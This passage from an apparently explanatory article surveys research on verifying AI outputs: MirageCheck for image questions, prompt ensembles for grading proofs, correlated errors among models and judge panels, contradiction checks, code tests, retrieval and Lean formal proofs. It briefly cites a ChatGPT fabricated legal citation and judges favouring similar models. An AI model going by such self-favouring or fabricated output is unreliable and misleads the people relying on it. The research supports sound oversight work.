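1. Contrast: the model answers the question again in a fresh context, and this time its answer is three. Another call, which sees both answers but not the image, writes a neutral question that separates them, such as "Where is each distinct bright area?"
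2. Measure: a fresh call sees the image and the new question, but neither answer, and writes down what it observes.
3. Bind: a last call receives this record and the two answers, in random order and without labels, and picks the answer that the record supports. The acceptance stands only if it picks the original one.

The second answer shows what needs checking but does not count as a vote. On two of the five datasets, treating it as a vote left accuracy at 63.0%. Using the recorded observation to choose between the answers raised accuracy to 64.3% and lowered false acceptance from 63% to 48%.

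Across six models and five datasets, false acceptance averaged 71% with a plain check and 45% with MirageCheck. The best competing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer, reached 59%. MirageCheck's improvement over that method is 14.6 points in the paper's abstract, but the paper's results by dataset imply 19.4 points.

The same averages imply that the true acceptance rate fell from 81% to 64%. MirageCheck rejected 26 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also 17 more of every 100 right ones. If a model gets 41 of 100 questions right, roughly the rate in one of the paper's experiments, the check removes about 15 more wrong answers and 7 more right ones. If the model gets 80 right, the check removes about 5 more wrong answers and 14 more right ones.

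Results on one dataset, PMC-VQA, show how much the extra steps add.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-verification | 72.5% | 85.2% |
| Reject if a second attempt, made without seeing the answer, disagrees | 64.9% | 81.3% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 68.6% |

MirageCheck is stricter, but it also discriminates better. Revoking acceptances at random until only 40.3% of wrong answers passed would leave 47% of right answers accepted, compared with MirageCheck's 68.6%. (The paper describes its own random control as matched to MirageCheck, but by the reported figures that control revoked only about a tenth of the acceptances.)

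MirageCheck needs about nine calls per question. On two datasets, it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote of plain checks using nine calls accepted 76%. These figures count only the cases in which every method compared gave a verdict, which were fewer than half.

MirageCheck did not help everywhere. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, its balanced accuracy was slightly below that of a plain check. In a five-round revision loop, it kept accuracy from falling but did not lead to corrections. Accuracy started at 41.2% and ended at 38.6% with plain checks and 41.3% with MirageCheck.

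Another experiment suggests why models need to be asked the right question. Five of the models judged claims about whether a region's centre lay left or right of the middle of an image, or above or below it. Without help, they were right 48% of the time. For left-or-right claims, giving them the true horizontal position raised this to 57%, while giving them the true vertical position gave 44%. The horizontal position is enough to settle a left-or-right claim, so these small models often failed to use decisive evidence.

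### Twelve calls instead of one

Naik and colleagues also ask the same model different questions, but about proofs. Their ensemble makes 12 calls. Five repeat a general grading prompt, and the other seven each have a narrower task, such as checking whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked or meets the conditions of every theorem it uses. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it.

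On ProofBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems with model-written proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ordinary prompts. Its verdicts from three runs on the same proof also agreed more often, 92.0% of the time compared with 76.8% before.

With the ensemble, gpt-oss-120b accepted 14% of flawed proofs and 86% of valid ones on IMO-GradingBench, both better than without it. The researchers had tuned the prompts on 200 proofs from this test, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the ensemble works. But the prompts also helped on the other two tests, and with models they had not been tuned for.

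The threshold of eight is a compromise between rejecting valid proofs and accepting invalid ones. One of the team's earlier error-hunting prompts, used alone, rejected 37.3% of valid proofs. The eight-vote rule lets a valid proof pass despite four mistaken objections, but it also lets an invalid proof pass if only four of the 12 calls notice the error.

Varying the prompts mattered more than the number of calls. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times gave worse results than the ensemble, even though the researchers chose the repeated prompt's voting threshold after seeing the results. Combining all the instructions in one long prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt. This fits the theory of repeated checks, in which extra votes add little when they are wrong on the same items.

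Training can also improve a model's judgment. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small Qwen2.5 models for correctly judging their own mathematics solutions. The models became 5 to 17 percentage points more accurate at judging another model's solutions, whereas training them to solve problems changed that accuracy by between −5 and +4 points.

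### How often different models make the same mistake

A different model is a natural verifier because it may not share the first model's gaps, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

In a collection of 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If errors fell at random among the three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

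Suppose a verifier accepts an answer only if it matches its own, and that it also gets half of the questions the generator missed wrong. If its errors were random, it would accept 17% of the generator's wrong answers. If the two models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both missed, it would accept 30%.

The 60% is not directly comparable to the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found between two models' self-consistent errors. The 9.6% comes from questions without listed options, and its denominator includes questions that the second model answered correctly.

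Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

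Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often just because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For two models that put average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the right option of an n-option question, the expected agreement is

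a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1).

If both models are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, they should agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.10/0.35, or about 0.28. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Among 130 models, more accurate models had higher CAPA, a measure of similarity between models, with models of similar ability from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the study does not establish what causes the similarity.

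Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

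Adding more judges runs into the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth as

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would make that happen on fewer than one item in the whole test.

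Comparing answers from different models still helps. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing the answer that different models agree on worked better than a majority vote among one model's own answers on all five tests. The lead on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest was 6.6 percentage points with four candidate answers and 20.0 points with 12. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 20-point lead amounts to six problems. A single model used as a verifier achieved almost none of the possible improvement on any test, and made the choice worse on some.

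### Does the second model need to come from another family?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how much a different model family reduces the errors that two verifiers share. They gave 15 open models, from five families, true and false claims from five fixed datasets. If two verifiers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

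p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table applies the formula to hypothetical verifiers.

| False claims each verifier accepts | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 (the same verdicts twice) | 20.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
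| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

The researchers measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. These figures come from one kind of linear probe, which reads a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. With this probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With a second kind of probe, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the direction of the difference depended on the probe.

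The last row of the table suggests that a more accurate verifier can help more than a less similar one. Shared errors were also less common with the probes than with the models' own yes-or-no verdicts (9.1% against 13.3%, when both accepted the same number of claims), almost entirely because the probes were more accurate.

Lu and colleagues found that verification across families brought the largest gains and self-verification the smallest. Most of the contrast in their study is between a model checking its own answers and checking another model's, whereas Gorbett and colleagues compared only pairs of different models, so the findings may not conflict. In the invented example, replacing a verifier that repeats its own verdicts with another model from the same family cuts shared errors from 20% to 9.8%. Using a model from a different family cuts them by only another 1.6 points.

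The studies also differ in who wrote the material being checked. Neither model in a pair had written the claims that Gorbett and colleagues used, so their experiment could not detect any effect of a model judging its own errors, or the effect Lu and colleagues found when the verifier's solutions resemble the generator's. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output. Lu and colleagues' cross-family averages include answers from many weak models, whose mistakes are easier to catch, so these averages may overstate the effect of changing family alone.

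A second model therefore seems worth having, but model family is a poor guide to choosing one. The share of false claims that two probes both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across combinations of model pair and dataset. An operator learns more by testing a particular pair on the kinds of questions it will face.

The models in the medical audit favoured their own answers, whether right or wrong, so using a different verifier would on average lower the acceptance rate for right answers as well as wrong ones.

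### Contradictions that reveal shared errors

Testing a pair of models normally requires an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute that uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one of the two claims is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, and a tester can detect it without knowing the right answer.

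Such contradictions can be common. In a test by Jin and colleagues, Phi-4-Multimodal judged two competing answers to the same question, one at a time. It accepted both in 187 of 255 cases. When the two answers were yes and no, it accepted both in 63 of 68.

The "consistency floor" is the share of pairs in which two models both accept both claims. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while the real rate of shared false acceptance is 10%. In the other four, both reject the true claim. Those verdicts are consistent, so they can't be distinguished from correct ones without an answer key.

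On four datasets, the floor detected 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' yes-or-no verdicts. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer yes, which produces many contradictions. When the researchers raised the cut-off to remove that tendency, the floor detected 30% to 78%. A verifier trained to be consistent could have a floor near zero and still share many errors with another verifier.

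Contradictions show the minimum number of accepted claims that are wrong, but not which ones. It is better to send contradictory pairs to a different kind of check than to reject them outright, which would discard one right acceptance for every wrong one. The method also needs a clear opposite, which a yes-or-no claim has but an essay or a long proof usually does not.

### Running the program

For computer code, an operator can run tests instead of relying on a verifier's opinion. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, compared the two approaches on 3,241 programs that seven models had written for 463 short tasks. A panel of seven other models read each program and voted on whether it was correct. Shu also ran a fifth of the available tests on each program and accepted the program if it passed them.

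The panel judged 82.4% of the programs correctly, and the partial test 87.6%. Shu defined a correct program as one that passes all the tests, so the partial test could never reject a correct one. Its roughly 400 errors were therefore all faulty programs that it accepted because the selected tests did not trigger their bugs. The panel made about 570 errors, but it leaned towards rejecting correct programs, so it may have let through fewer faulty ones despite its lower accuracy.

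Running more tests of the same kind helped little. Using 80% of them instead of 2% raised accuracy from 87.4% to 88.7% at most. Similar tests tend to miss the same faults, as similar verifiers do.

One task was to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. A program by Claude Opus 4.7 correctly returned 1 for n = 1 and 18 × 10ⁿ⁻² for larger n. For n = 2, for example, ten numbers start with 1 (10 to 19) and eight more end with 1 (21, 31, ..., 91), which makes 18. The panel rejected the program by four votes to three, and one of the judges had made a mistake in its own derivation. The tests accepted the program because they check only whether its output matches the correct numbers, not whether its formula looks convincing.

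How an operator combines the test with the panel also matters. When the test replaced one of the seven votes, taken from the majority side, accuracy rose only to 85.6%. A single vote can change the outcome only when the panel splits four to three, which happened for 16.2% of the programs, and about two thirds of the panel's errors came with larger majorities. As one vote among seven, the test lost more than a third of the improvement it brought alone, so a strong outside test should be able to overrule the models.

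### Looking up the source

Some factual claims can be checked against a source. Opening the cited page was enough to show that the citation to *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was false. A search tool can give a model the same kind of evidence, which helps most when the model's memory holds no answer or a false one. It can also provide information about changes that happened after training.

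Krumdick and colleagues' experiment suggests how much such evidence could help. Human-written reference answers greatly improved verifiers' verdicts on questions they had gotten wrong themselves, though incorrect reference answers led them to reject correct responses. A retrieved document plays a similar role, but nobody has confirmed that it is correct or that it answers the question.

A model that uses retrieval must therefore still find a relevant, reliable source and decide whether it supports the claim. If ChatGPT had cited *J.D. v. Azar*, the case that is actually on that page, a search would have confirmed that the case exists, even though it has nothing to do with the airline's bankruptcy. A search about a popular myth may return the same pages from which the model learned it. A rule that rejects any claim without a source would also reject true claims about obscure subjects.

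### Proofs that a program can check

Checking the reasoning in a formal proof requires no judgment. In a system such as Lean, a person or a model writes the statement and the proof in a precise language, and a program checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results.

The flawed proof about the product of four consecutive numbers would fail this check. Its last step relies on the rule that every number divisible by 2, 3 and 4 is divisible by 24. Lean would require a proof of the rule, and none exists. Anyone repairing the proof would have to write out the missing argument, which Lean would also check.

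This is why Adamczewski and Bloom could accept GPT-6 Astra's 2026 refutation of a conjecture about colouring graphs without relying on any model's assessment of it. If the checking program works and the proof adds no unproved assumptions, the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if the model that wrote the proof would have approved a bad one.

However, many valid proofs never reach the checker. Naik and colleagues note that automatic translation into formal language still struggles with the range and ambiguity of proofs written for people. An operator who accepted only proofs with a formal version would falsely reject every valid proof that nobody managed to translate. A failed translation is weak evidence against the original proof, because the mistake may be in the translation.

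A checker also cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its users meant to prove. For example, the Erdős–Straus conjecture concerns writing 4/n as a sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another discards the remainder, so 4/5 and 1/2 are both 0. If someone wrote the conjecture using this meaning of the division symbol, the resulting statement would be easy to prove. For every n above 4, both 4/n and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 would be 0. For n = 3 and n = 4, both 4/n and 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/3 would be 1.

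Lean would correctly accept that proof, but the real conjecture would still be open. Aletheia's solutions to altered versions of Erdős's problems had the same weakness, though they were written in ordinary language. Someone who understands the problem still has to check that the formal statement and the definitions it uses match the intended problem. The statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.
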